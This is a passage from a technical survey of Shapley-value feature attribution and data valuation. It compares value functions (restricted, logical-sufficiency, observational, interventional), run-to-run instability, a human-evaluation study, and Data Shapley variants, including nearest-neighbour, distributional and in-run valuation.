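Taufiq and colleagues use the density only to decide which inputs count. They choose a region $Z$ of realistic inputs and average the output over the interventional draws that fall inside it:

$$v(S)=\mathbb{E}\bigl[f(X)\mid do(X_S=x_S),\,X\in Z\bigr]=\frac{\mathbb{E}\bigl[f(X)\,\mathbf 1(X\in Z)\mid do(X_S=x_S)\bigr]}{P\bigl(X\in Z\mid do(X_S=x_S)\bigr)}.$$

Here $\mathbf 1(X\in Z)$ is 1 for realistic inputs and 0 for others. The definition works with a causal graph over the features, but in their main experiments Taufiq and colleagues intervene only on the model's inputs, as Janzing and colleagues do. In that case, the analyst redraws the absent features as usual and discards any combination outside $Z$.

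$Z$ can be defined as the set of all inputs whose density exceeds a threshold, or as the smallest region that contains a chosen share of the data. The two-feature example shows that the choice matters a great deal. If $x_2$ is set to 1, very low values of $x_1$ fall outside $Z$, so the average of the remaining values rises above zero. The table gives the results for regions of the second kind.

| Value function | $v(\{2\})$ | Credit of $x_1$ | Credit of $x_2$ |
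|---|---|---|---|
| Interventional | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Restricted, $Z$ holds 99.9% of the data | 0.17 | 0.91 | 0.09 |
| Restricted, $Z$ holds 95% | 0.44 | 0.78 | 0.22 |
| Restricted, $Z$ holds 50% | 0.76 | 0.62 | 0.38 |
| Observational | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.40 |

Leaving out only the least likely 5 percent of cases already gives the unused feature more than half of its observational credit.

The restricted credits satisfy linearity, and they add up to $f(x)$ minus the average output over $Z$. They also satisfy symmetry, so two features get equal credit if the model, the density and $Z$ all treat them alike. Taufiq and colleagues also prove that a feature the model does not use gets no credit if $Z$ is a box, with a separate range for each feature, and the unused feature's range covers all its values in the data. Whether an input lies in $Z$ then does not depend on that feature. But a box cannot exclude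 unrealistic combinations of individually ordinary values, which are the main reason for restricting the inputs. For other regions, Taufiq and colleagues argue that zero credit would be misleading, because $f$ has the same outputs inside $Z$ as a function that is 0 outside $Z$, and that function does depend on the feature.

Their robustness condition, which differs from Yeh and colleagues', requires that if two models differ by at most $\delta$ inside $Z$, each coalition's value differs by at most a fixed multiple of $\delta$, however much the models differ outside $Z$. The restricted value function meets this condition with a multiple of 1, while the interventional, observational and joint baseline value functions do not meet it with any multiple. Among all value functions that average the model's output and meet the condition, the restricted one draws its inputs from a distribution as close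 as possible to the interventional distribution.

Taufiq and colleagues tested the method on two features with a correlation of 0.85, using a model equal to $x_1$ and a second model that matched it on 99.9 percent of the data. For each of 500 cases, they checked which feature got the larger credit. With the first model, $x_2$ got the larger credit in none of the cases under the interventional version, 4 percent under the restricted version, about 20 percent under the joint baseline averaged over many baselines, and more than 30 percent under the observational version. With the second model, the share rose to over 50 percent under the interventional version and to about 10 percent under the restricted version, which was the lowest of the four. A perfect estimate of $Z$ would have kept the restricted credits the same for both models, so the rise under that version probably reflects estimation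 error.

They also used criminal records of 6,172 defendants in Florida and crime statistics for communities across the United States. Their classifiers decided every realistic case by race alone or, for communities, by the white share of the population. The data included two invented columns that were correlated with race but did not affect decisions in realistic cases. The restricted method ranked race first in most cases and never put an invented column first. The other three methods put an invented column first more often than race. The test favoured the restricted method, which used the same estimate of $Z$ as the classifiers to define "realistic". In practice, an auditor would have to guess where a model's behaviour changes.

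The method requires modest extra computation. It needs only a yes-or-no judgement for each input, so it is less sensitive to errors in the density than the joint baseline. It works poorly when realistic inputs fill only a small part of the input space, because most draws then fall outside $Z$ and the credits move far from the interventional ones. Strongly related features cause this problem, and they are also the reason for restricting the inputs to realistic ones.

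### Testing whether features guarantee a prediction

Joao Marques-Silva and his co-authors reject value functions that average the model's output. They work in logic-based explanation, where researchers look for sets of features that are *sufficient* for a prediction. A set is sufficient if the model gives the same prediction for every possible input that has the same values for those features. It is minimal if dropping any feature would make it insufficient. A feature is *relevant* if it belongs to at least one minimal sufficient set.

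*SHAP scores fail pervasively even when Lipschitz succeeds* (Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva, 2024) gives a small example in which the usual credits contradict relevance. A classifier has two binary features and assigns class 1 whenever $x_1=1$. When $x_1=0$, it assigns class 3 if $x_2=1$ and class −5 if $x_2=0$. The input to explain is (1, 1), which is in class 1. Fixing $x_1=1$ guarantees class 1 whatever the value of $x_2$, so $x_1$ is relevant and $x_2$ is not.

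Létoffé and colleagues assume that all four inputs are equally likely. The features are then independent, and the observational and interventional value functions agree.

| Features in $S$ | Average class | Is class 1 guaranteed? |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | No |
| $x_1$ | 1 | Yes |
| $x_2$ | 2 | No |
| Both | 1 | Yes |

Adding $x_1$ first raises the average from 0 to 1, and adding it second lowers the average from 2 to 1. These contributions cancel:

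$$\phi_1=\tfrac12(1-0)+\tfrac12(1-2)=0,\qquad \phi_2=\tfrac12(2-0)+\tfrac12(1-1)=1.$$

The irrelevant feature gets all the credit. Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2024), in *Towards trustable SHAP scores*, keep the Shapley formula and replace the value function with

$$v(S)=\begin{cases}1&\text{if fixing the features in }S\text{ guarantees the prediction,}\\0&\text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

The last column of the table now supplies the values, with 1 for "yes" and 0 for "no":

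$$\phi_1=\tfrac12(1-0)+\tfrac12(1-0)=1,\qquad \phi_2=\tfrac12(0-0)+\tfrac12(1-1)=0.$$

This is a voting game like the parliaments described earlier, with sufficient sets as the winning coalitions. A feature gets zero credit if and only if it is irrelevant. Renaming the classes doesn't change the credits, so the method also works for classes with no numerical order. For numerical predictions, the analyst sets a tolerance within which two outputs count as the same. But the credits are never negative, so they cannot show whether a feature raised or lowered an output.

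The example depends partly on treating class labels as numbers. If the classes are dog, cat and horse, their average is meaningless. Létoffé and colleagues also consider a milder repair, in which $v(S)$ is the probability that the prediction stays the same. In the example, this gives $x_1$ a credit of 1/2 and $x_2$ a credit of 0, so an expectation can also rank the features correctly. They tested this repair on six small decision trees with a total of 112 possible inputs. The standard SHAP software ranked an irrelevant feature above a relevant one for 43 inputs, and the repaired version did so for none.

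But the milder repair doesn't always work. When a yes-or-no classifier predicts "yes", it is identical to the usual value function. Létoffé and colleagues prove that for every number of features from four up, some such classifier gives an irrelevant feature at least as much credit as any other feature. They also construct continuous and smooth regression models in which the only relevant feature gets zero credit.

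These results show that the usual credits cannot serve as a test of sufficiency, but it is less clear that they are wrong as averages. In the first example, the model uses $x_2$, though not when $x_1=1$, and learning that $x_2=1$ raises the expected output from 0 to 2. Asking why the output differs from its average is different from asking which features guarantee that output.

### The cost of checking every input

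Checking a guarantee can be much harder than estimating an average. Létoffé and colleagues prove that computing the new credits exactly is NP-hard for some Boolean circuits whose usual credits are fast to compute, so an efficient algorithm for all such circuits is unlikely to exist. For a model written out as a complete table, the computing time is polynomial in the size of the table, but the table grows exponentially with the number of features.

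*The Explanation Game* (Marques-Silva, Huang and Létoffé, 2025) made the approach practical with a tool called nuSHAP. It samples random orders of the features and checks sufficiency on a sample of inputs instead of all possible ones. A set of features passes if every sampled input that matches the explained input on those features gets the same prediction as it. With $m$ features and $n$ sampled inputs, one check takes time at most proportional to $mn$.

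In tests by Marques-Silva and colleagues, nuSHAP took between 1.5 and 4.5 seconds per explanation on ten tables, compared with up to 28 seconds for SHAP, though SHAP was faster on several of the small tables. On handwritten digits, nuSHAP took 49 seconds and SHAP took 281. They call the results accurate for the data but not necessarily for the model. Because a sample can miss counterexamples but cannot contain false ones, the only possible error is to judge a set of features sufficient when it isn't, and sparse data make this more likely.

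The all-or-nothing test is also coarse. Huang, Létoffé and Marques-Silva (2025), in *Rigorous Feature Importance Scores based on Shapley Value and Banzhaf Index*, propose giving partial value to sets that rule out only some ways of changing the prediction. In their example with three features, changing one feature never alters the prediction. Changing features 1 and 2 together can alter it in one way, 1 and 3 in four ways, and 2 and 3 in two. Fixing any two features guarantees the prediction, so the all-or-nothing credits are 1/3 each. The graded version gives a coalition value for every change it blocks, and the Shapley formula then assigns the three features 36, 21 and 43 percent of the total. For decision trees, the computing time is polynomial in the number of paths through the tree.

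*Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution*, an April 2026 overview by Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva, still relies on sampling and lists exact computation as an open problem. It calls for reassessing the most significant conclusions in the many publications that used SHAP. That demand is too broad, because many of those publications used SHAP to describe average effects rather than to establish guarantees.

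### Rare inputs with a veto

Logical relevance does not depend on how likely an input is. Suppose a model approves a loan when $x_1=1$ and $x_2=1$, and rejects it otherwise. Half of all applicants have $x_1=1$, but only one in a million has $x_2=0$, and the features are independent. For an approved applicant, fixing $x_1$ alone does not guarantee approval, because $x_2$ could still be 0. Fixing $x_2$ alone does not guarantee it either, so each feature gets a credit of 1/2. With the usual value function, $x_1$ gets practically all the credit and $x_2$ gets a credit of less than one millionth.

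The first answer suits an engineer who must rule out every failure, or a developer worried that someone will deliberately set $x_2$ to 0. An applicant who wants to know what mattered in her case will learn more from the second answer.

In the logical test, a single impossible input, such as a 35-year-old whose life stage is "older", can break a guarantee of sufficiency just as a real applicant can. The interventional average gives such an input a small weight, and the joint baseline and manifold-restricted value functions reduce that weight further. Checking sufficiency only on observed cases excludes impossible inputs, but it also excludes rare cases that the data happen not to contain.

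The counterexamples also depend on how likely each input is. In the classifier with classes −5, 1 and 3, suppose $x_2=1$ in 90 percent of cases instead of half. The usual credits become −0.8 for $x_1$ and 0.2 for $x_2$, so the relevant feature now has the larger absolute credit. Different outputs for the cases with $x_1=0$ would make the credit for $x_1$ zero again, so the mathematical result stands. But how often such reversals occur in practice depends on the distribution of real inputs, and assuming that every input is equally likely ignores that distribution.

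## How far the formulations disagree on the same model

In small examples, one value function can give a feature most of the credit while another gives it none. To measure how much value functions disagree on trained models, researchers keep the model fixed and change only the value function. *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (Chen, Janizek and colleagues, 2020) compares the observational and interventional versions this way, first in a simulation and then on health, loan and gene data.

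### Correlation, loans and genes

The simulated model is $f(x)=x_1+2x_2+3x_3$. The features are normal with mean 0 and variance 1, and all three equal 1 in the input being explained. The interventional credits are 1, 2 and 3 however the features are correlated. The table gives the exact observational credits for two cases, one where only $x_2$ and $x_3$ are correlated and one where every pair has the same correlation.

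| Correlation | Interventional | Observational, only $x_2$ and $x_3$ correlated | Observational, all pairs correlated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1, 2, 3 | 1, 2, 3 | 1, 2, 3 |
| 0.5 | 1, 2, 3 | 1, 2.25, 2.75 | 1.58, 2, 2.42 |
| 0.9 | 1, 2, 3 | 1, 2.45, 2.55 | 1.92, 2, 2.08 |

In the bottom right cell, $x_1$ gets almost as much credit as $x_3$, although its coefficient is a third as large. The order of the features never changes, but the gaps between their credits become so small that a slight error could reorder them. Chen, Janizek and colleagues found that sampled estimates of the observational credits converged more slowly as the correlation rose, so the errors tend to be largest where the gaps are smallest.

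They next fitted a linear model of five-year mortality to survey data on 25,535 Americans, using age, income, blood pressure and waist circumference. Body mass index was in the data but not in the model. The two formulations gave similar credits when the only players were the model's four features. When body mass index was added as a fifth player, the interventional formulation gave it zero credit, but the observational formulation gave it some of the credit that had gone to the other four. Much of the disagreement therefore came from the choice of players.

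The credit-risk study trained a logistic regression on loans from LendingClub, a peer-to-peer lending site, to predict which borrowers would default. It ranked each applicant's features by Shapley value, replaced as many as ten of them with their average values, one after another in ranked order, and tracked the predicted log odds of default, the scale on which a logistic regression is linear. Following the interventional ranking lowered the predicted risk far more than following the observational one.

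No ranking can lower the score faster than the interventional one, because on the log-odds scale the interventional credit is $\beta_i(x_i-\mu_i)$, which is exactly how much the score falls when feature $i$ moves to its average. The study still shows that observational credits can mislead an applicant who wants to change the model's output, because some of the credit goes to features that barely affect it. But the test changes one field at a time and holds the others fixed, which a real applicant often cannot do.

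In the gene study, Chen, Janizek and colleagues used the model only as a tool for learning about biology. They took measurements of 1,000 genes in patients with acute myeloid leukaemia, a blood cancer, picked 40 of the genes at random, and simulated a drug response equal to the sum of those 40 plus noise. They then fitted a lasso, a linear regression that sets many coefficients to zero, and ranked the genes by their average absolute credit. Ranking by observational credits placed more of the 40 true genes near the top than ranking by interventional credits did, and both did better than chance.

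When several genes are correlated, a lasso tends to keep one and drop the others, and it may drop a true cause. A dropped gene can still receive observational credit, because it shares the credit of the correlated gene that the lasso kept. Genes that merely correlate with a cause also gain credit, but in these data the benefit outweighed the harm. The simulation also favoured observational credits because no gene was an effect of the drug response, which ruled out the sign reversals that Martin and Haufe found when a feature is a consequence of the outcome.

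Chen, Janizek and colleagues also replaced the lasso with an elastic net, a regression that spreads weight over correlated features. Interventional credits for the elastic net found the genes about as well as observational credits for the lasso. Fitting the elastic net took seconds, while preparing the observational calculation for the lasso took six hours. This comparison changes both the model and the value function, but it suggests that finding the genes depended on spreading credit among correlated genes, which either the model or the attribution method can do.

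### More ways to fill in an absent feature

Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020), in *Explaining by Removing*, compared a wider range of rules on one tree-based model that predicts income from 12 census features. They measured the distances between the rules' attributions for 256 people. Drawing the absent features together from whole rows gave nearly the same attributions as drawing each one separately, so either the features were only weakly related or the model made little use of their relationships. A surrogate trained to estimate the observational value also gave fairly similar attributions. Filling in a typical value or drawing uniformly from a feature's range gave very different ones.

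The choice made more difference for a network that reads handwritten digits. In one example, the blank space at the top of a four matters because it distinguishes the digit from a nine. But blank pixels have a value of zero, so if the filler value is also zero, removing one changes nothing and it gets no credit.

A zero baseline can make the credits depend on how the data are coded. Chen, Covert and colleagues describe a linear model that uses height, weight and sex. For the same man and the same prediction, his sex gets a credit of 0 under one coding and −10 if the codes for men and women are swapped. With the average as the baseline, the credit is the same under both codings.

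### Repeated runs of the same method

Comparing single runs of two methods is informative only if each method gives roughly the same answer every time. In *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, Hwang, Lee and colleagues tested this on four data sets and five types of model. They call it *explanation multiplicity* when one method gives substantially different explanations for the same case. In their main experiments, they explained each case five times, drawing 100 background cases for each run, and compared all ten pairs of runs.

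The differences were extreme for one applicant in a German credit data set, to whom a neural network gave a 94 percent probability of being a bad risk. One of five runs attributed this mainly to the credit amount, existing credits and loan duration, and another to savings, the checking account and credit history. Across the five runs, existing credits ranked anywhere from second to eleventh, and no feature was in the top three in more than three runs. For the median applicant, three features were in the top three in at least four of the five runs.

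For the same type of network, two runs disagreed on the leading feature in 4 percent of comparisons on the German data, 6 percent on a diabetes data set, and 43 percent on a larger data set about late loan payments. The credits usually changed very little between runs. Many features probably had nearly equal credits, so small changes reordered them.

More sampling reduces the disagreement, but the effect depends on whether the method samples background cases, coalitions or both. On the late-payment data, using 1,600 background cases instead of 100 reduced the share of comparisons with different top-three sets from 49 to 19 percent. On the diabetes data, the disagreement almost disappeared when each run used all the training cases and every coalition. On the German data, using all the training cases still left a disagreement of about 9 to 13 percent under most sampling methods. The 16 features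 in that dataset form 65,536 coalitions, and each run used at most 1,024 of them, so the choice of coalitions probably caused the remaining disagreement.

Using cluster centres as the background made the runs agree much more closely with one another, but often on a different answer from the one the full background gave. For a decision tree on the late-payment data, the top three features differed from those for the full background in 89 percent of comparisons, compared with 6 percent for random samples. An analyst who checked only whether the runs agreed would therefore prefer the cluster centres.

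Hwang and colleagues also repeated the calculation with an observational estimator. They explained the predictions of two fixed neural networks for 79 diabetes cases, and again compared five runs of each method.

| Network | Value function | Leading feature differs | Same top-three set |
|---|---|---|---|
| FT-Transformer | Interventional | 7.1% | 73.8% |
| FT-Transformer | Observational | 5.2% | 85.7% |
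| Multilayer perceptron | Interventional | 9.0% | 80.1% |
| Multilayer perceptron | Observational | 5.8% | 82.2% |

Averaged over the two networks, the top-three sets were identical in 77.0 percent of comparisons for the interventional version and 83.9 percent for the observational one. These figures measure each method's consistency with itself, not how often the two formulations agree. The difference may be due to the amount of sampling rather than to conditioning, because the observational estimator used 1,000 random draws and the interventional one used 100 background cases. The observational estimates could also be stable without being accurate.

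### What people found clear and useful

Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking XAI Evaluation*, tested whether the choice of value function matters to people who use the explanations. Their 37 participants, including five professional fraud analysts, completed 3,735 case reviews. The cases came from five data sets on maternal health, personal credit, home-equity loans, income and card fraud. For each data set, they trained a logistic regression and a tree-based model.

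Participants saw the model's risk score and, in most cases, a bar chart of the four largest credits with short written explanations. They could also inspect the underlying data. They then decided whether the case was a risk, rated their confidence as weak, moderate or strong, and rated the explanation as clear or confusing. The display was the same for all eight value functions, and participants did not know which one they were seeing.

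The table gives odds ratios, adjusted for case difficulty and participant experience. A ratio of 1.5 for clarity means that the odds of a "clear" rating were 1.5 times the average for all explanations. For confidence and accuracy, the comparison is with cases that had no explanation. The study used faster estimates of feature importance than the reference calculation. The last column gives the average share of the reference calculation's top three features that were also in the top three of the faster estimates.

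| Value function | Clarity | Confidence | Accuracy | Top-three match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline of zeros | 0.57 | 1.20 | 1.04 | 0.90 |
| Baseline of averages | 1.17 | 1.49 | 1.05 | 0.85 |
| Uniform draws | 0.79 | 1.02 | 0.84 | 0.85 |
| Interventional | 1.18 | 1.11 | 0.76 | 0.84 |
| Each feature drawn separately | 1.52 | 1.20 | 1.19 | 0.82 |
| Observational | 1.23 | 1.58 | 0.99 | 0.72 |
| Counterfactual background | 1.25 | 1.55 | 1.02 | 0.63 |
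| Background filtered by model output | 0.68 | 1.30 | 0.79 | 0.88 |

Participants found the explanations clearest when the method sampled each absent feature separately, although this creates more unrealistic inputs than sampling whole rows. Observational credits, counterfactual credits and credits based on a baseline of averages raised confidence the most. No value function reliably improved accuracy, but with standard errors of 0.14 to 0.23, moderate gains or losses are still possible.

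Oliveira e Silva and colleagues see a risk of automation bias, or over-reliance on a machine's advice. More confidence without a detectable gain in accuracy is a reason for concern, but it is not direct evidence of automation bias, because people can become more confident without deferring more to the model.

The study also tested whether standard metrics predict these human judgements. One metric measures how quickly the model becomes uncertain as features are removed in order of importance. Others measure how few features share most of the credit, or how much the credits change when the input changes slightly. After adjusting for case difficulty and participant expertise, none of the metrics was positively associated with clarity or confidence. Explanations that concentrated the credit on fewer features were associated with lower confidence. The baseline of zeros did best on the feature-removal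 test but had the lowest clarity rating. The background filtered by model output gave the most concentrated credits, and participants often found them confusing. The metrics may still be useful for checking whether an explanation describes the model correctly.

Oliveira e Silva and colleagues trained the same kind of neural network to estimate all eight sets of credits, so that differences in algorithms would not affect the comparison of definitions. They conclude that the observed differences come from the definitions. The table makes this doubtful for the observational and counterfactual versions, which the networks estimated least accurately. Their leading feature matched the reference in only 63 and 53 percent of cases, respectively, compared with at least 80 percent for every other version. These two versions also raised confidence the most, and the study cannot show whether the definition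 or the poor approximation was responsible.

### Separating the sources of disagreement

Let $\hat\phi^A$ and $\hat\phi^B$ be the credits that two methods give a feature for the same prediction. The difference between them has three parts:

$$\hat\phi^A-\hat\phi^B=\underbrace{(\phi^A-\phi^B)}_{\text{different question}}+\underbrace{(b^A-b^B)}_{\text{estimation error}}+\underbrace{(\varepsilon^A-\varepsilon^B)}_{\text{sampling noise}}$$

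Here $\phi$ is the exact Shapley value for each method's value function. The noise $\varepsilon$ changes from run to run and averages out over many runs. The estimation error $b$ is the error that remains after averaging.

An analyst can measure sampling noise by repeating the calculation with different random seeds and keeping everything else fixed. Chen, Covert and colleagues measured the total error of several sampling methods by comparing their results with the exact credits that TreeSHAP gives for tree models with a single baseline. When they added 100 features that had no effect on the model, the sampling methods converged more slowly.

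Repeating the calculation does not reveal estimation error. In the same survey, all the observational methods have systematic error, while some interventional methods have none. Path-dependent TreeSHAP has no sampling noise, so it returns the same inaccurate estimate of the observational value every time. To measure estimation error, researchers need data with a known distribution or another exact benchmark.

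*Stable and Faithful Explanations for Knowledge Tracing* (2026), which explains models of students' learning, describes the two versions of TreeSHAP as answering different questions. But the path-dependent version also introduces error, so the difference between the two versions' credits reflects both that error and the difference in the questions.

To isolate the effect of the formulation, a study must keep the trained model, input, players and background population fixed. Retraining alone can change an explanation. On their two smaller data sets, Hwang and colleagues generally found more disagreement between explanations of retrained models than between repeated explanations of one model.

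The scale of the output must also stay the same. *Is Shapley Explanation for a model unique?* (2021) shows that explaining a model's probability, its linear score or its final decision can change both the sign of a credit and which feature is most important. Suppose a logistic model has one feature, and half the population scores 4 while the other half scores −10. The average score is −3 and the average probability is 0.49. A new applicant with a score of −1 has a probability of 0.27, so her feature gets a credit of +2 on the score scale and −0.22 on the probability scale.

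The table shows how far each study separates the three sources.

| Study | Does the value function change? | Estimation error | Sampling noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chen, Janizek and colleagues, simulation | Yes | None, because the distribution is known | Measured with 20 repeated estimates |
| Chen, Janizek and colleagues, loans and genes | Yes | Unknown; the observational method assumes normal features | Not separated |
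| Covert and colleagues, census | Yes | Judged against separate models for each subset of features | Limited by sampling until the estimates converged |
| Hwang and colleagues, random backgrounds | No | Compared with the full background | Measured with five runs |
| Hwang and colleagues, two value functions | Yes | Unknown for the observational version | Measured within each method |
| Oliveira e Silva and colleagues | Yes | Measured, but larger for two versions | Not separated |

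Only the three-feature simulation separates all three sources. The loan result doesn't depend on the estimation error, because even perfect observational credits could not outperform the interventional ranking on that test. The gene result is less certain, since a more accurate observational estimate might have found more or fewer of the true genes.

When sampling noise is as large as it was on the late-payment data, even two identical value functions could appear to disagree on the leading feature nearly half the time. Sarpong and Commey recommend that every paper presenting Shapley attributions name its value function. Readers also need to know how the value function was estimated and how much the credits vary between runs, but software may not provide this information. Gnasso notes that neither *shapr* nor *xplainfi*, another package for feature importance, provides confidence intervals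 with established coverage for its observational importances.

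## Training data as players: what a subset of examples is worth

The value functions so far all describe one trained model, which stays the same while the analyst varies its inputs. When the players are training examples, every coalition produces a different model. To find out what a coalition is worth, the analyst trains a model on the examples in it and then scores that model:

$$v(S)=\text{score}\bigl(\mathcal A(S)\bigr).$$

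Here $\mathcal A$ is the learning algorithm, which turns a set of examples into a model, and the score might be the model's accuracy on a set of test cases. This value function is called the *utility function*, and Ghorbani and Zou (2019), in *What is your data worth?*, call the Shapley values it produces *Data Shapley*.

Suppose 1,000 patients each contribute a medical record to a model that predicts heart disease. Ghorbani and Zou estimate each record's value by averaging over random shuffles, as is usual for large games. In each shuffle, they add the records to the training set one at a time and train a new model from scratch after each addition, which takes 1,000 training runs per shuffle. They credit each change in score to the record just added.

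Most of those runs are nearly useless, because the thousandth record hardly changes a model already trained on 999. The test score is also slightly uncertain because the test set is finite. Ghorbani and Zou therefore stop each shuffle once the score is within a small tolerance of the score for the full data set, and give the remaining records zero for that shuffle. They set the tolerance by resampling the test set to measure how much the score varies. On data sets of 4 to 14 examples, which were small enough to compute exact values, the correlation between estimated and exact values was 0.98 or higher. On larger sets, using only the first quarter of each shuffle gave values with a rank correlation of about 0.8 with those from complete shuffles.

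Shapley values were tested on three small data sets of emails, flowers and clothes in which some examples had been deliberately mislabelled. Checking examples in order of Shapley value, lowest first, found the wrong labels with fewer inspections than checking them in order of leave-one-out score. For two of the three models, leave-one-out order did little better than random order.

### Why the feature distinctions do not carry over

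A training example can be left out without replacing it with anything, so the choice between observational, interventional and causal value functions does not arise in the same form. Retraining without the example is already an intervention that a developer can carry out, although some subsets, such as those with three examples, are too small to train a model anyone would deploy.

A distinction like the causal one still applies when one training example is derived from another. For example, developers often add rotated or cropped copies of a photograph to a training set. The copies could not exist without the original, but the usual utility function assigns values even to coalitions that contain a copy without its original.

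Besides the learning algorithm and the score, the analyst has to choose whether to value an example within one data set or across a population of possible data sets, and whether to consider many hypothetical training runs or only the one that took place. The analyst can use the score to adapt a model to a new purpose. Ghorbani and Zou trained a classifier of skin lesions on 1,155 images from a web search, but scored it on images that specialists had taken. Removing the images with negative values and giving more weight to the most valuable ones raised accuracy from 29.6 to 37.8 percent.

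### Two copies and a third example

A small example illustrates the effects of the other choices. Let A and A′ be identical training examples. A model trained on only A, only A′, or both scores 0.6. The empty set scores 0, and a third example, B, adds 0.3 to the score of any training set, so the full set scores 0.9.

Leave-one-out assigns A a value of 0, because A′ is still there when A is removed, and it assigns A′ 0 for the same reason. It assigns B 0.3. Under Data Shapley, A comes before A′ in half of the orders and adds 0.6, and in the other half it adds nothing, so its value is 0.3. A′ and B also get 0.3.

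### A substitute learner

Retraining takes up almost all of the computation in Data Shapley. Jia, Dao and colleagues avoid it in *Efficient Task-Specific Data Valuation for Nearest Neighbor Algorithms* (2019) by using a classifier that only has to store the examples. To classify a new case, it finds the $K$ stored examples most similar to that case and looks at their labels. The value of a coalition is the number of these neighbours with the correct label, divided by $K$.

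Number the examples from nearest to farthest, and let $c_i$ be 1 if example $i$ has the correct label and 0 otherwise. The exact Shapley values are then

$$s_N=\frac{c_N}{N},\qquad s_i=s_{i+1}+\frac{c_i-c_{i+1}}{K}\cdot\frac{\min(K,i)}{i}.$$

The calculation starts with the farthest example and works inwards. Examples next to each other in the ranking can replace each other in almost every coalition, so their values differ only if one label is correct and the other is not. The last fraction is the probability that fewer than $K$ closer examples have joined when example $i$ arrives, which must be true for example $i$ to be among the $K$ nearest.

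With $K=1$ and three examples whose labels, from nearest to farthest, are correct, wrong and correct, the values are 5/6, −1/6 and 1/3 respectively. They add up to 1, the score of the full set. The middle example has a negative value because it turns a right answer into a wrong one when it is added after the farthest example and before the nearest. By additivity, averaging the values over the test cases gives the values for a whole test set.

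Most of the computation goes into sorting the examples by distance. On one server, Jia and colleagues needed 11 seconds per test case for a million images and 203 seconds for ten million, which an approximate version reduced to 44 seconds. *Efficient Data Shapley for Weighted Nearest Neighbor Algorithms* (2024) describes the unweighted classifier as the only frequently deployed model for which exact Data Shapley is efficient. In *A Note on "Efficient Task-Specific Data Valuation for Nearest Neighbor Algorithms"*, Wang and Jia (2023) revised the score to better reflect the classifier's performance. The revised score detected mislabelled examples better on most of their data sets, and the running time stayed within the same order of magnitude.

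These values describe the nearest-neighbour classifier, but an analyst usually cares about some other model. For a neural network, Jia and colleagues suggest running the classifier on the features that feed the network's last layer and choosing $K$ so that the classifier performs similarly to the network. But similar accuracy does not guarantee similar values. Ghorbani and Zou valued the data from 22 British health centres for predicting ten kinds of cancer. The values under logistic regression and under nearest neighbours had an average rank correlation of 0.32, and for one cancer the correlation was negative. They did not use a network's features for this comparison, and doing so might have brought the two rankings closer.

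The substitute also handles redundancy crudely. It gives A and A′ equal values, as symmetry requires, but it also gives equal values to two quite different examples if they have the same label and are next to each other in the ranking.

### A population in place of one data set

A Data Shapley value holds only within one data set. Someone who sells an example because it was valuable among her own data cannot promise that it will be as valuable among the buyer's. Ghorbani, Kim and Zou (2020), in *A Distributional Framework for Data Valuation*, therefore average an example's Data Shapley value over random data sets of size $m$ that contain it. This *distributional Shapley value* simplifies to

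$$\nu(z)=\mathbb E\bigl[v(S\cup\{z\})-v(S)\bigr],$$

where $S$ is a random sample from the population and its size is equally likely to be any number from 0 to $m-1$.

Suppose that data sets contain three examples, that two-thirds of the population are copies of A and the rest are copies of B, and that a second copy of either adds nothing. A is then worth 0.29 and B 0.21. If only a tenth of the population are copies of A, A's value rises to 0.54 and B's falls to 0.11. An example's value now depends on how common it is in the population rather than on whether the seller's file happens to contain a copy.

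Ghorbani and colleagues prove that if small changes to an example have little effect on the score, then similar examples have similar values, and an example's value is similar in similar populations. This lets an analyst estimate the value of examples not yet collected. It also helps make their algorithm about a hundred times faster than earlier ones, and *Efficient computation and analysis of distributional Shapley values* (2020) speeds up the computation further.

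In a simulated market, a broker listed these values as prices, and all the buyers found them fair. Their agreement depends on needing data from much the same population. The choice of $m$ also matters, since one more example is usually worth less to a buyer who already has a large data set. When the task is to estimate a population's average, an example is worth more the closer it is to that average, so people with unusual records would earn less.

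### One training run in place of many

Retraining measures an example's average contribution to the models a training algorithm could produce. A company may want to know what the example contributed to the particular model it trained. These contributions can differ because training starts from random parameters and takes the examples in a random order.

Wang, Mittal and colleagues (2024), in *Data Shapley in One Training Run*, divide the credit within a single run. A neural network learns in many small steps. At each step, the algorithm takes a batch of examples, computes a gradient $g_i$ for each one, and moves the parameters $w$ against the sum of these gradients. Let $\ell$ be the loss, a measure of error, on a validation case that is not in the training data. The utility of a subset $S$ of the batch is the fall in this loss if only the examples in $S$ had contributed to the step:

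$$v_t(S)=\ell(w_t)-\ell\Bigl(w_t-\eta\sum_{i\in S}g_i\Bigr),$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate, which controls the size of the step. An example's In-Run Data Shapley value is the sum of its Shapley values over all steps. Because the steps are small, a standard approximation gives each one directly:

$$\phi_i\approx\eta\,g_{\text{val}}\cdot g_i-\frac{\eta^2}{2}\,g_i^{\top}H\sum_j g_j.$$

The first term is positive if the example pushes the parameters in a direction that reduces the validation loss. The second term, which depends on the curvature $H$ of that loss, reduces the example's credit when other examples in the batch push the parameters the same way.

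For instance, take a model with one parameter, currently 0, and a validation loss of $\tfrac12(w-1)^2$. If one copy of A moves the parameter to 0.5, the loss falls from 0.5 to 0.125, a gain of 0.375. Two copies in the same batch move the parameter to 1 and reduce the loss to 0, so each copy gets half of the 0.5 gain, or 0.25. With the first term alone, each would get 0.5, twice its share. The second copy adds another 0.125 to the gain because it moves the model further in the same step.

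Wang, Mittal and colleagues showed how to compute both terms during normal training. Computing only the first adds little training time, and computing both roughly doubles it. They tested the method on GPT-2 small, a 2019 language model that is tiny by current standards. Training took about four days on one GPU. Around 16 percent of the training texts had negative values. After they removed these texts and retrained, the model reached the same test loss in about 25 percent fewer steps.

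The method also shows when during training an example helps. With a mathematical text as the validation case, general web pages helped in the first few steps, then did harm, and eventually made almost no difference.

In-Run values divide up the progress of the actual run, but they do not predict the result of retraining without an example, because every step starts from parameters that the full data set produced. If an example changed the parameters at step 10, its effect is still present at step 1,000, even in the calculation for a subset without that example. Wang, Mittal and colleagues therefore make too strong a claim when they interpret the total for a subset $S$ as the change in loss over the whole run if training had used only $S$.

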